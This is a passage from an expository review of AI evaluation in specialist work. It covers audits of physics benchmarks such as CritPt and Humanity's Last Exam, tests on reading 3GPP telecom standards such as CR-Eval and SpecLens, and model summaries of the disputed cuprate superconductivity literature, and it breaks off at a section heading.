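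CritPt shows the largest rise of the three expert-written tests, and repairs to the questions explain little of it. When Ansari and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol on the 56 challenges with their original wording, it scored 82.6%. Repairing the questions and removing two challenges added only about five points.

The 14 omitted challenges can't explain the rest of the difference. Artificial Analysis's score of 32.3% on 70 challenges means that fewer than 23 were solved. Even if all of those were among the other 56, the score on the 56 would have been about 40%. So at least 42 points of the difference come from how the two groups ran and graded the same questions.

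Several things differed between them. Ansari and colleagues ran the model in its Codex harness with tools, and tools had already more than doubled GPT-5's score in Zhu and colleagues' original experiments. CritPt's official grader uses scripts to convert an answer into a fixed format and compare it with a private key. The auditors used their own solutions as the key and a model as the judge. They suspect that the scripts reject many correct answers, as PHYBench's program did. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it case by case, because the official solutions and the verdicts on individual questions are secret. The auditors could also use AI tools to work out their solutions, as long as they verified the results themselves. If a tool's mistake ended up in a solution, the model under test might well make the same mistake and be marked correct.

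A separate check supports the higher figure. Ansari and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic, which had experts correct 31 of CritPt's problem statements and then measured 88.4% for its own model, Fable 5.1. Anthropic has an interest in a high score, and its check isn't a strict replication because it used a different judge and different corrections. But two groups that corrected the test separately both got results near 88%.

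It therefore seems safe to say that these tests scored models too low. I am less sure of the exact new figures, especially the one for HLE-Physics. It is also unsafe to rank the models by these scores, because GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 had tools on the three expert-written tests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools on any test.

### Why a hard test collects bad questions

Humanity's Last Exam accepted a question only if leading models failed it. Question writers made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter and went to human reviewers. The filter was meant to keep the exam difficult, but such a filter also passes almost every question with a wrong answer key.

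Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong answer key, and that the models used as a filter can solve 80% of the sound ones. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share of faulty questions rises from 5% to 21%. If the models can solve 95% of the sound questions, the share rises to 51%. Unless somebody checks the answers, using better models as a filter increases the share of faulty questions. The exam's reviewers were not expected to verify each solution in full.

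Several groups have since estimated the share of faulty answers, with different results. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research organisation FutureHouse compared the chemistry and biology answers with published literature and found about 29% of them incorrect or misleading. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI replied with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. The figure rose to 25% when they counted every question that at least one expert disputed. They estimate 15.4% for the exam as a whole.

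They argue that one reviewer can easily miss a decades-old paper that answers the question, and that some questions rest on a contributor's own unpublished experiments. The first point is a good reason to use several reviewers, but the second is a weaker defence, because if no outside expert can check an answer, nobody can tell whether a model that disagrees with it is wrong.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. The team works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those tested. Outside experts checked each question and answer, models attempted each question up to eight times, and the team's own experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged. Two separate teams of experts proposed corrections to the repairable questions, which produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed unresolved.

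Some of the revisions changed only the explanation that accompanies an answer, which doesn't affect scores, so not all of that 73% had a wrong question or answer. The scores give a rough estimate of the share that did. GPT-5.2 gained about 10 points on the full set and about 38 points on the items whose question or answer the team had changed. If its results on the other items stayed the same, the changed items make up about a quarter of the set, and most of the other models' scores give a similar fraction. This estimate is close to FutureHouse's figure, though it covers more subjects and leaves out faults among the unresolved questions. The gains on the changed items were largest in physics and in biology and medicine. Because Zhai and colleagues repaired these items and kept them in, the gains can't come from dropping questions that the models had failed.

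The faults also made models look overconfident. After the repairs, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy) fell from 63 to 28 on the changed items. The model had often been confident in answers that the original key marked wrong.

Such repairs can be debatable, as one question about speculative decoding shows. In this technique, a small model drafts tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. The question was what share of tokens the system should accept if the same model plays both roles. The original answer was slightly less than 1, because graphics chips round the two calculations differently. The repaired answer is exactly 1, the theoretical value. An engineer could defend the original answer. Here too, the question should have specified whether to assume ideal hardware.

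### Contamination, and what it costs to prevent

On balance, these faults made scores too low. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training text, can make them too high. This is a particular concern for UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics because their source material is public. A model that contradicts a faulty answer key can't have copied its answer from that key, but an answer that matches a correct key could have been copied.

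Zhu and colleagues took several precautions with CritPt. Contributors changed a published result, applied a known method to a new system, or asked for an intermediate step that a paper had skipped. They avoided answers such as 0, 1/2 and π, which are common enough in physics that a model might guess them, and asked for answers such as long decimals or complicated formulas. The organisers kept the solutions private.

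Humanity's Last Exam released its questions and answers but held back a second, private set. A model that does much better on the public set than on the private one has probably seen the public questions in training. The organisers also looked for questions that models could answer only with web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. But an agent with web access could now, in principle, look up the exam's published answers. This makes CritPt's corrected score stronger evidence of physics ability than the one for HLE-Physics.

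Keeping solutions secret makes a test harder to check. The Yale auditors had to solve the CritPt challenges themselves because they couldn't see the official solutions, and they still can't say which of the original verdicts were wrong. PHYBench has 500 questions, but its developers have published solutions to only 100 and didn't provide the rest when the auditors asked. An organiser could avoid this problem by showing the solutions to outside auditors who agree not to publish them.

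### The mistakes that remained

After the corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol still got 45 of the 462 remaining questions wrong in at least three of four attempts. Ansari and colleagues describe three recurring patterns but don't count how often each occurred.

Sometimes the model did the physics correctly but answered a related question instead of the one asked. One problem asks for the sum of three symmetry factors, numbers that correct for double counting in particle physics diagrams. In all four attempts, the model found the right factors, 48, 16 and 128, but added their reciprocals instead. In a problem about interference of sodium light, it used the one wavelength that the question excluded.

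It also missed cases that a question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question covers a range of values for how easily electrons hop between atoms, including zero. The model accepted the claim that the material is a superconductor, but without hopping, the electrons can't carry a current through it. In a CritPt challenge, it treated some parameters as real numbers when they could be complex, which dropped terms that can change the sign of the result.

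The third pattern was using a correct result where it doesn't apply. One question concerns a projectile that explodes in flight. The centre of mass continues along the original path, and the model used this fact to relate the fragments' landing places. But the fragments can land at different times, so their landing places may not be their positions at any one moment. In another problem, three attempts used a minus sign from a paper that calculates a slightly different quantity. The weaker agents in TheoPhysEval made the same kind of mistake with the Page time.

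A physicist can look for each of these mistakes without redoing the whole calculation, by rereading the question, trying extreme cases, and checking the conditions under which a borrowed result holds.

### How to test specialist understanding

These audits suggest a procedure for anyone who wants to know how well a model handles a specialist field.

1. Write questions whose answers nobody has published and nobody could guess. Changing a published calculation is often enough, provided that the old answer no longer fits. Don't select questions by whether a current model fails them, or at least check much more carefully the ones that survive such a filter.

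2. Have a second expert solve each question from its wording alone, before seeing the first expert's answer. If the two disagree, find out why before testing any model. This would probably have caught the −√2, and it is much cheaper than an audit after publication.

3. State the conventions: units, signs, normalisations, the number of dimensions, and whether to include limiting cases. Experts tend to leave out what everyone in their own group takes for granted, so the second expert should come from a different group and keep a list of everything they had to assume.

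4. Check whether answers are equivalent, whatever form they take. For formulas, a program can substitute several random values for each symbol and compare the results. With P = 10, both versions of the rope tension give 1.36. Zhu and colleagues handle very complicated answers by asking for a short program and running it on test cases. A person should look at whatever the grader rejects, since even then some correct work may fail, as happened to nine runs in FrontierPhysics.

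5. Audit passes as well as failures, and apply the same rule for excluding a question to both. Ideally the auditors don't know which is which. A random sample will do for the passes, but it has to be large enough. If auditors check 50 accepted answers and find nothing wrong, up to about 6% of all accepted answers could still be bad (at 95% confidence).

6. Run every question several times, with the same model version, tools and reasoning effort. Report both mean@k and pass@k. On the corrected HLE-Physics questions, GPT-5.6-Sol had a mean@4 of 79% and a pass@4 of 91%. After correcting a test, rescore the old answers on the surviving questions too, so that readers can separate the effect of the corrections from that of a new run.

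7. Give the same questions to human experts who didn't write them, with the same tools and a realistic amount of time. Without this comparison it is hard to know what a good score would be. If experts dispute 15.4% of the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a model that always sided with the experts would score only about 85%.

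## Reading and correcting technical standards

A technical standard sets out how products from different manufacturers must behave so that they work together. Phones and base stations from rival companies can connect because they all follow specifications written by 3GPP, the standards body for mobile networks. Reading a standard means working out what it requires of a device in a particular situation, and sometimes noticing that it contains no rule for that situation, whereas a physics problem ends in a number that someone can check.

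### Why standards are hard to read

The obvious obstacle to reading and correcting technical standards is their length. 3GPP groups its cellular network specifications into numbered Releases. In *Can Large Language Models Automate the Refinement of Cellular Network Specifications?*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that Release 8, from the start of 4G, has 59,258 pages, and that Release 18 had 195,752 as of March 2025. At two minutes a page, Release 18 would take about 6,500 hours to read, or more than three years of full-time work.

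Few pages of a technical standard make sense alone. *MM-Telco* (Kumar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) sorts the references inside 3GPP documents into four kinds: those to another clause of the same document, a clause of a different document, a whole specification, and a figure. Some ordinary words also have fixed meanings in standards. "Shall" marks a requirement and "may" marks a permission, so a reader who mistakes "may" for careless wording will report a deliberate option as a fault.

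The specifications also mix two kinds of writing. Tables and a formal notation define which messages are valid, while English prose describes what a device does when it receives one. The notation allows far more combinations of messages and fields than the prose can cover, as Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*

Finally, standards keep changing. 3GPP maintains several Releases in parallel, so two wordings of one clause can be in force at once, each for its own Release. Dong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Revision Is the Evidence*, traced clauses through 112 specifications and found an average of about 16 versions per clause. They then gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the relevant records and asked it questions about these revisions. It answered 52% correctly when the records were unordered, 60% when they were sorted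 by date, and 73% when they were grouped by clause to show which version replaced which. The evidence was the same each time, so much of the difficulty lay in reconstructing the revision history. Larger models may need less of this help.

### How a Change Request corrects a specification

Anyone who wants 3GPP to alter a specification has to submit a form called a Change Request through a member organisation, such as Apple or Qualcomm. On the cover sheet, the submitter identifies the specification and its version, and classes the change as a correction, a new feature, an editorial fix or one of a few other types. The submitter also briefly explains why the change is necessary, what it consists of, and what would happen without it. The affected clauses follow, with the edits shown as tracked changes.

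A working group of specialists has to agree to the request, and a plenary meeting has to approve it. 3GPP then publishes a new version of the specification, typically within a month. Equipment can take much longer to change. *The Revision Is the Evidence* cites an earlier study of 14 weaknesses in commercial phones and networks. By that study's minimum estimates, half of the weaknesses persisted for more than five years after 3GPP corrected the text.

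An approved correction contains a faulty passage, an expert's explanation of the fault and an agreed repair. That makes it a ready-made exam question.

### CR-Eval: finding old mistakes again

Dong, Zhang and colleagues turned these corrections into a test called CR-Eval. They downloaded 205,374 approved Change Requests, and their software could extract the contents of 189,904. An open model, Llama-3.1-70B, picked out 4,869 that concerned security. The team kept the 529 that also appeared in another group's list of security corrections. They then checked these by hand and removed the unusable ones, such as those that only added new text and so had no faulty passage to show a model. This left 200 cases.

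Each case provides three tasks. In *find a weakness*, the model gets only the original passage and must identify what is wrong with it and why that matters. In *outline a revision*, it also gets the expert's explanation and must propose a repair. In *explain a change*, it gets the old and new wording and must explain why the wording changed.

GPT-4o graded each answer against the text of the Change Request on a five-point scale, and the top two grades counted as correct. Eight PhD students in network security checked its grading. They often disagreed with each other, but GPT-4o usually agreed with the majority. It was given the reference answer but not the original question, so it would probably have marked an answer wrong for identifying a different, equally real fault in the passage.

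The table shows how many of the 200 cases each model solved. The figures aren't whole numbers because the team used the pass@k formula to estimate them from ten attempts per case.

| Model | Find a weakness, one try | Find a weakness, five tries | Outline a revision, five tries | Explain a change, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89.0 | 127.9 | 194.0 | 162.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 79.0 | 127.3 | 179.2 | 169.5 |
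| DeepSeek-R1 | 9.2 | 19.4 | 198.3 | 151.3 |
| GPT-4o | 16.0 | 29.2 | 188.0 | 122.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 18.1 | 174.0 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 27.2 | 57.8 | 186.7 | 148.4 |

Nearly every model could easily outline a revision, since the explanation contains most of the answer. Finding the weakness was much harder. OpenAI's o3-mini found it in 127 of 200 cases within five tries, and in 89 on a single try.

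Model size had little to do with performance. Llama-3.1-70B found slightly fewer weaknesses within five tries than the 8-billion-parameter version (16.4 against 18.1), and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 found fewer than the 7-billion one. The two models that did well had both had extra training in reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 had too, but it was no better than GPT-4o at finding weaknesses, although it was the best at outlining revisions. Reasoning training may therefore have been necessary for a high score on this task, but it wasn't sufficient.

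### What fine-tuning added

The last row of the table shows a model that Dong, Zhang and colleagues trained themselves, starting from Llama-3.1-8B. They trained it first on 3GPP specifications and related text, then on Change Requests in general, and finally on the security-related ones. The experts' explanations are short, often a single sentence, and training on them directly made the model worse, so the team had larger models expand each explanation into a fuller argument and trained on the expanded versions.

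Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama on security data raised the number of weaknesses it found within five tries from 18 to 58. That was twice GPT-4o's score but less than half of o3-mini's, even though o3-mini had no special training for the task. The 70-billion-parameter Llama reached about the same level after fine-tuning on the same data, which suggests that the training data was limiting performance.

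The fine-tuned model found 58 weaknesses without hints. It found 103 when given one sentence about the underlying cause, distilled from the reference answer, and 81 when given five broad suggestions, such as "inadequate authentication". So in many cases the model had the knowledge to describe the fault but needed a hint to apply it.

The fine-tuned model also identified the weaknesses behind all 30 published attacks the team tested it on, but the researchers had already selected the relevant clauses, and the model had ten tries at each. Similarly, every passage in CR-Eval is faulty, so its scores don't show how many false alarms an engineer would have to check.

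### Could the models have seen the corrections?

3GPP publishes its Change Requests and the corrected specifications, so a general model may well have been trained on some of the answers. Dong, Zhang and colleagues removed any example that shared a run of 20 words with a test answer when training their own model, but they had no control over the data OpenAI or Google had used.

Word-for-word recall seems unlikely to explain the scores. *The Revision Is the Evidence* checked 500 recent Change Requests and found none that the tested model could reproduce. Without documents to consult, Qwen3-8B answered 8.5% of the questions about revisions, and the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 13.4%. Neither is a frontier model, though, and a model can learn the point of a correction without reproducing it verbatim. It might also have been trained on the corrected clause and detect that the old wording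 lacks something.

The CR-Eval scores offer some indirect evidence that memory alone isn't enough to find the weaknesses. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had also trained on huge amounts of public text, but they found few of them. Reasoning might also help a model use a half-remembered correction, though, so memory may still have contributed. A cleaner test would use only corrections that 3GPP approved after the model's training data ends.

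### Finding gaps without an answer key

Another way to avoid the problem is to look for faults that don't come from a list of past corrections. In September 2026, Dang and colleagues used a system called SpecLens to look for situations in which a device can receive a valid message but the specification doesn't determine what the device should do.

Their definition treats a device as a machine that moves from one state to another when a message arrives. Let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states that the specification allows when a device in state s receives message m. If the set has exactly one member, the case is well specified. If it is empty, the specification has a *gap*. If it has two or more members, there is a *fork*, where two manufacturers can both follow the standard yet build devices that behave differently.

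One gap is in the procedure where one part of a base station asks another to release a phone's connection. The specification has no rule for when the receiving part doesn't have that connection.

Dang and colleagues first gave whole specifications to two frontier models, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, and let them work as agents with no set procedure. The models reported 530 problems, of which 244 (46%) were genuine. In another 185, the model mistook a choice the specification deliberately left open for an omission. For example, one model reported that the rules for prioritizing traffic were incomplete, even though it quoted the clause that leaves the matter to the operator. The remaining 101 were mostly about invalid messages, matters covered in other documents, or editorial slips.

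SpecLens takes one procedure at a time and collects every clause that the procedure refers to. It asks a model separate questions about when a rule applies, what effect it has, in what order things happen, and whether a step must eventually take place. For each possible gap or fork, the model lists the behaviours that the text would allow. An ordinary program then compares them and drops the cases with no observable difference. The search repeats until at least 80% of the findings in two consecutive rounds are repeats.

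With GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, this produced 197 findings across 36 procedures. For 40 of the findings, the team compared the code of two open-source network implementations and confirmed they handled the case differently. Two experts checked the other 157 against the specifications, and both accepted 145. That makes 185 supported findings out of 197, or 94%, at a cost of about 38 cents each.

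The 46% and the 94% come from different reviews, so the exact difference means little, but it is too large for that alone to explain. In four procedures the team checked, Opus 5 fully recovered only 14 of SpecLens's 36 findings, so the frontier models weren't simply finding the same gaps and adding more speculative ones. SpecLens is also far from complete, though the total number of gaps is unknown. When three different models ran the same workflow, only 5% to 17% of the gaps they found were common to all three, depending on how strictly the findings are matched.

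### Answering questions about standards

Most tests in this field use questions with known answers and don't require the model to find faults. The best known is TeleQnA, from 2023, which has 10,000 multiple-choice questions about telecommunications. Only a fifth of them concern the content of standards specifications, and nearly half come from research papers. In the original results, GPT-4 scored 74% overall and 87% on vocabulary, but only 64% on standards specifications (recounted in Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, *6G-Bench*, 2026).

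General models have since improved by about ten points. *TelecomGPT-R1* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 83.8% for GPT-5, 84.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 85.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are overall scores, so they don't show how far the models have caught up on the standards questions. Several other general models score between 83% and 84%. The scores could be this close because the remaining questions are hard for all the models, or because some reference answers are wrong.

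Standards put so much information in tables that table reading deserves a separate test. *TeleTables* (Ezzakri, Piovesan et al., 2026) tests 20 open models on 500 questions about tables from thirteen 3GPP specifications. When given the table, the best models answered more than 90% of the questions correctly. Accuracy fell as the tables became more complicated and the questions needed more steps.

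Ferrag and colleagues quote a TeleTables score of 90.9% for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, whereas Wang and colleagues list 30% for the same model. The lower score most likely comes from asking the questions without showing the model the table. If so, it measures whether the model has memorised thousands of tables, which engineers don't try to do. The higher score is the relevant one for someone who can give the model the document.

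### Specialised models against general ones

GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, runs a public leaderboard of telecom tests. When it released the second version of its benchmarks, it reported that general frontier models led overall but fine-tuned models did better on some operational tasks. In March 2026, it launched a programme to develop open models for the industry, including a family from AT&T (GSMA, 2026).

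Wang and colleagues built one of the strongest specialised models, TelecomGPT-R1-27B, from the open general model Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on 92,380 worked solutions, then on 12,500 further problems where a program rewarded good answers. They report an average of 89.6% on seven leaderboard tests, 14 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, they tested their own models on an easier version of one of the seven, TeleTables, and apparently did not do the same for most of the other models. The average in the table below therefore excludes TeleTables.

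| Model | Kind | TeleQnA | Naming the responsible working group | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T OTel-LLM-8.3B | specialised | 91.2% | 81.4% | 90% |
| TelecomGPT-R1-27B | specialised | 91.2% | 84.2% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | general | 85.2% | 70.0% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | general | 84.4% | 66.0% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | general | 83.8% | 58.0% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | general | 81.3% | 45.3% | 61% |

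The lead over Gemini shrinks to about ten points, and AT&T's much smaller model matches TelecomGPT-R1. Ten points is still a lot, but part of it probably reflects practice at these particular tests. One test asks which 3GPP working group is responsible for a passage, and Wang and colleagues trained their model on questions of exactly that type. They removed training questions that matched a test question and its answer exactly, which would leave paraphrases in. A model could also identify the responsible group without knowing what the passage requires.

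Their training experiments suggest that the skills involved are fairly separate. Training on one kind of telecom task improved performance on that task but did little for the others, and sometimes made performance on them worse. General models seem to lack specific facts. Even when GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro received the correct answer to a working-group question, they could produce a valid argument for it only about half the time. Once the team supplied the missing facts, the models produced at least one valid argument for every question.

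The general models in the table are no longer the best available, and the comparison doesn't include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so it can't show whether specialised models are still ahead. A specialised model can lose its lead quickly. On CR-Eval, o3-mini overtook the fine-tuned model before the fine-tuned model's makers had published.

Two other tests go beyond reading. *TeleCom-Bench* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses records from live networks run with equipment from ZTE, the researchers' employer. Eight models scored above 90% at recognising what an engineer was asking for, but only about 30% at proposing a solution. Proposed solutions are harder to mark because a network can often be repaired in more than one way. In *6G-Bench*, 22 models had to choose the best decision in scenarios about future networks, and they scored from 22% to 82%. Its topics come from standards work,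 but it measures planning under uncertainty more than the ability to read a specification.

### Other standards, and the bodies that write them

There is little evidence from outside mobile networks. Dang and colleagues also ran SpecLens on a handful of procedures from the documents that define DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and had to change less than a tenth of the workflow. It found forks even in DNS, one of the internet's most mature protocols. One minor example concerns a serial number that a server must increase whenever its records change. The documents don't specify the size of the increase, and a single update containing three changes raised the number by one on two servers and by three on another.

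*KG2QA* (Luo, Wan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about International Telecommunication Union standards. The model's score rose from 19 to 67 on a measure of how many short word sequences an answer shares with the reference answer. The higher score is weak evidence of understanding, because "the device shall respond" and "the device shall not respond" have opposite meanings but share most of their words.

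None of these tests covers building codes or the industrial standards of ISO and IEC. It would be risky to assume that the results carry over, particularly because a model may have seen much less of the ISO and IEC standards in training. ISO and IEC sell most of their standards, while 3GPP publishes its specifications and corrections for free.

Standards bodies have begun to consider how AI could affect their work. In March 2026, the World Wide Web Consortium, which writes the standards for web pages, published *Use of Large Language Models in Standards Work*, a note on where such models can help its members and where they can cause problems. The note offers guidance and doesn't measure how well the models do the work. 3GPP has been reviewing how it writes and corrects specifications, and its draft report (3GPP, 2025) includes a survey about its Change Request tools. Formats that clearly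 record which text replaced which would make the specifications easier for both engineers and models to use.

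## Summarising a field whose experts disagree

Since 1986, physicists have known about cuprates, ceramics made of copper, oxygen and other elements. Some cuprates conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures up to about −140 °C, far warmer than earlier superconductors. Physicists still don't agree on why. They have published thousands of papers on the question, covering different materials and instruments, and there is no agreed answer to check a summary of those papers against.

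To summarise a field whose experts disagree, a writer has to notice when a later experiment overturned an earlier one, separate what a team measured from what it concluded, and work out whether two findings conflict at all. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026), a test built from medical studies, distinguishes four cases: the findings are compatible, they differ because the studies' conditions differed, some evidence linking them is missing, or they really do disagree. When they really do disagree, a good answer weighs the studies' methods instead of just saying that the evidence is mixed.

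### Twelve experts and 67 questions

*Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models* (Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could summarise the cuprate literature as an expert would. The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, but the graded answers date from December 2024, so the scores are out of date.

The study's panel of 12 experts recommended 15 review articles. The team collected the papers cited in those reviews, added 28 newer ones, and used a language model to sort all 3,279 papers into theory and experiment. The 1,726 experimental papers became the study's library. The experts also wrote 67 questions, some of which had no agreed answer.

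Four of the six systems (GPT-4o, Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro) searched the open web. The fifth, Google's NotebookLM, answers from documents its user uploads, which here were the 1,726 papers. The team built the sixth, using the same papers. It splits each paper into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar wording get similar numbers. It then finds the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's and passes them to a model, which writes the answer.

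Nine experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. They gave 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) for each of four qualities: balance between competing views, completeness, brevity and supporting evidence.

NotebookLM scored highest on balance, completeness and evidence, with a statistically significant lead over each of the other five systems on all three. In the paper, NotebookLM is also slightly ahead of the web systems on brevity, but Venugopalan and Kim (2026), who both worked on the study, call it the least succinct of the six in *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions*.

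Guo and colleagues conclude that a curated library improves answers, but the support for this is weaker than it looks because most of it comes from NotebookLM. The custom system had the same papers, yet its answers were not significantly more complete than those of any web system. The published significance tests also suggest that it scored lower on evidence than GPT-4o, Perplexity and Gemini, since they show a much clearer difference between NotebookLM and the custom system than between NotebookLM and those three. The team attributes the custom system's weaker results to its simple method of finding passages. The team also told both library systems to present different points of view but describes no such instruction for the web systems, so the prompt may account for part of the difference in balance.

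### The quantum critical point question

One question was "What is the evidence supporting the quantum critical point scenario of cuprates?" Physicists dope a cuprate by changing its composition to add charge carriers. A quantum critical point is a doping level at which the material would change from one phase to another at absolute zero. Fluctuations around that point could explain some of the strange behaviour of cuprates at higher temperatures. The evidence is mostly indirect, and the experts expected a full answer to include ten separate lines of evidence.

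The answers from NotebookLM and the custom system both included a peak in the specific heat at low temperature and electrical resistance that rises in direct proportion to temperature, which are two of the ten expected lines. In an ordinary metal at low temperature, resistance rises roughly with the square of temperature. Both answers also mentioned a change in the Hall coefficient, which physicists use to count charge carriers. That touches on two more expected lines, a peak in the Hall number and a jump in the number of carriers per copper atom from x to 1 + x, where x is the doping.

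NotebookLM covered another line only loosely, a change in the pattern of electron states from separate arcs to a complete surface. Both answers left out the other five:

- electrons that appear to grow heavier in measurements called quantum oscillations
- a large thermopower (the voltage that a temperature difference produces)
- kinks in ultrasound measurements
- responses that depend only on the ratio of frequency to temperature
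- X-ray measurements of how far ordered patterns extend

The systems failed to find key papers on quantum criticality that were in the library, because those papers didn't contain the words "quantum critical point". A physicist knows that if electrons grow heavier near a certain doping, that is a sign of such a point, even if the paper doesn't use the term. A user could search for each sign by name, but only if they already knew which signs to look for.

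NotebookLM did better at describing the disagreement. It set out three views. In the first, a critical point near a doping of 0.19 drives the strange behaviour. In the second, the order in the electrons' charge ends separately, at 0.16. In the third, the critical point comes from some hidden kind of order. This helps a newcomer who might otherwise mistake one school's view for the whole field's.

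### When balance is a mistake

Another question was about the symmetry of the electron pairs that carry the current. NotebookLM correctly answered that most evidence favours a form called d-wave, but it also presented an early proposal that some cuprates have a different form, s-wave, as still plausible. Later papers in its library had revised that view, so giving both sides misinformed the reader. NotebookLM also cited neutron scattering as evidence, though that technique can't measure the symmetry, and two of its references weren't about cuprates.

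The graders found similar failures in the other systems. The web systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes presented speculation as fact. All six did well on questions whose answer was a definite number.

None of the systems could check an author's interpretation against the data in a figure. One of the experts' questions was how large the vortices in these superconductors are. They wanted a particular microscope image, whose scale bar shows a width of about 100 ångströms (ten billionths of a metre), but neither of the two systems that could return images found it.

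### Counting opinions in 18,000 papers

In *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) measured what papers in the same field claim. They started with 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, about 18,000 in total. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and experts refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms of superconductivity. GPT-5-mini then scored each paper's support for each mechanism from 0 to 5.

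Only 5,446 papers scored above zero for any mechanism. The most common mechanisms were magnetic fluctuations, crystal vibrations, and direct interactions between electrons. The results differ between families of materials and shift when physicists discover a new family. For example, support for magnetic fluctuations rose quickly after physicists discovered cuprates, a rise that matches the field's known history.

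Cheng and colleagues tested how stable the scores were by taking 50 random papers and varying the prompt, the wording of the abstracts, the randomness of the output and the model. The overall spread of scores changed little, with the largest differences between models. But if these papers were typical, only about 15 of them supported any mechanism. A similar overall spread can also hide disagreements about individual papers, and the team reports no blind check by experts. The test shows that the method is fairly consistent, but it doesn't establish that the scores are accurate.

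They also tried giving influential papers and newer techniques more weight:

O* = Z × O × C × (average of e^(−0.05(2026 − t)) over the paper's techniques)

O is the original score, C is the paper's number of citations, t is the year physicists introduced the technique, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. A technique from 2016 counts about 4.5 times as much as one from 1986, however good the measurement. A paper with 1,000 citations counts ten times as much as one with 100, even if many of those citations are criticisms.

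One result suggests that this weighting can mislead. Crystal vibrations are the textbook explanation for superconductivity in pure elements, yet the weighting reduced their share of support. Cheng and colleagues suggest that it may be highlighting new reinterpretations, but it could simply be favouring fashionable papers. They acknowledge that citations don't establish truth and that their method doesn't fully separate findings from interpretations. Its results are best read as a summary of what well-cited authors have argued.

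### Newer models under blind grading

The closest later test of newer models is *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), which used 102 meteorology articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The original definition describes warm, dry air above a moist layer, but later authors have used the name for different things. Schultz had led a published review of the same articles, so the team knew what a good summary should contain.

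They gave all 102 articles to three tools and asked for a critical synthesis on ten themes. Schultz and Alexandra Anderson-Frey, a storm researcher who hadn't worked on the earlier review, rated the results from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one.

| Tool and model | Accuracy: Schultz, Anderson-Frey | Insight: Schultz, Anderson-Frey | Average of five criteria: Schultz, Anderson-Frey |
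|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 4.3, 3.6 | 4.2, 2.5 | 4.3, 2.8 |
| NotebookLM (Gemini 3.5) | 4.2, 3.7 | 3.4, 2.3 | 3.7, 2.8 |
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 3.7, 3.8 | 3.2, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.9 |

The ratings can't establish which tool is best. Schultz clearly preferred Claude, while Anderson-Frey rated all three about the same, and the two gave identical marks only 24% of the time. But both rated every synthesis higher for accuracy than for insight. This may be partly due to the prompt, which had strict rules against unsupported statements and included no request for interpretation.

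All three tools overstated how much the literature agrees. NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", although the prompt forbade calling anything a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it. One synthesis described the plume as warm and *moist*, repeating a mistake that appears in several of the articles. A model that follows the most common description will repeat widespread mistakes.

The tools also had trouble judging how fully an article covered the plume. All three recognised the 18 articles that discuss it substantially. But of the 84 that only mention it in passing, Codex classed 79% as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Claude 40%. Anyone relying on those labels would greatly overestimate how much research exists on the subject.

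Each tool had only one attempt, and the test predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two strongest models in TheoPhysEval.

### Conflicts hidden in prose

Conflicts seem to be harder to recognise when they are buried in ordinary scientific writing. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, created sets of logical constraints that can't all be true. For example, at least one laboratory must be wrong if one finds that genes A and B are always in the same state, another finds the same for B and C, and a third finds that A and C are always in opposite states.

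In each puzzle, one solution satisfied the most constraints, while another satisfied fewer but fitted what biologists would expect. When the researchers stated the constraints directly, GPT-5.6 Sol chose the solution that satisfied the most constraints in 90% of cases and Claude Opus 5 did so in 96%. When they rewrote the same constraints as reports from different laboratories, Opus 5 often chose the solution biologists would expect instead. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers changed less, and the changes weren't statistically significant.

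Scientists are also right to be suspicious of surprising results. But if a summary plays down a finding because it is unexpected, the reader may never learn that the evidence contradicts what was expected.

### Citing the right piece of evidence

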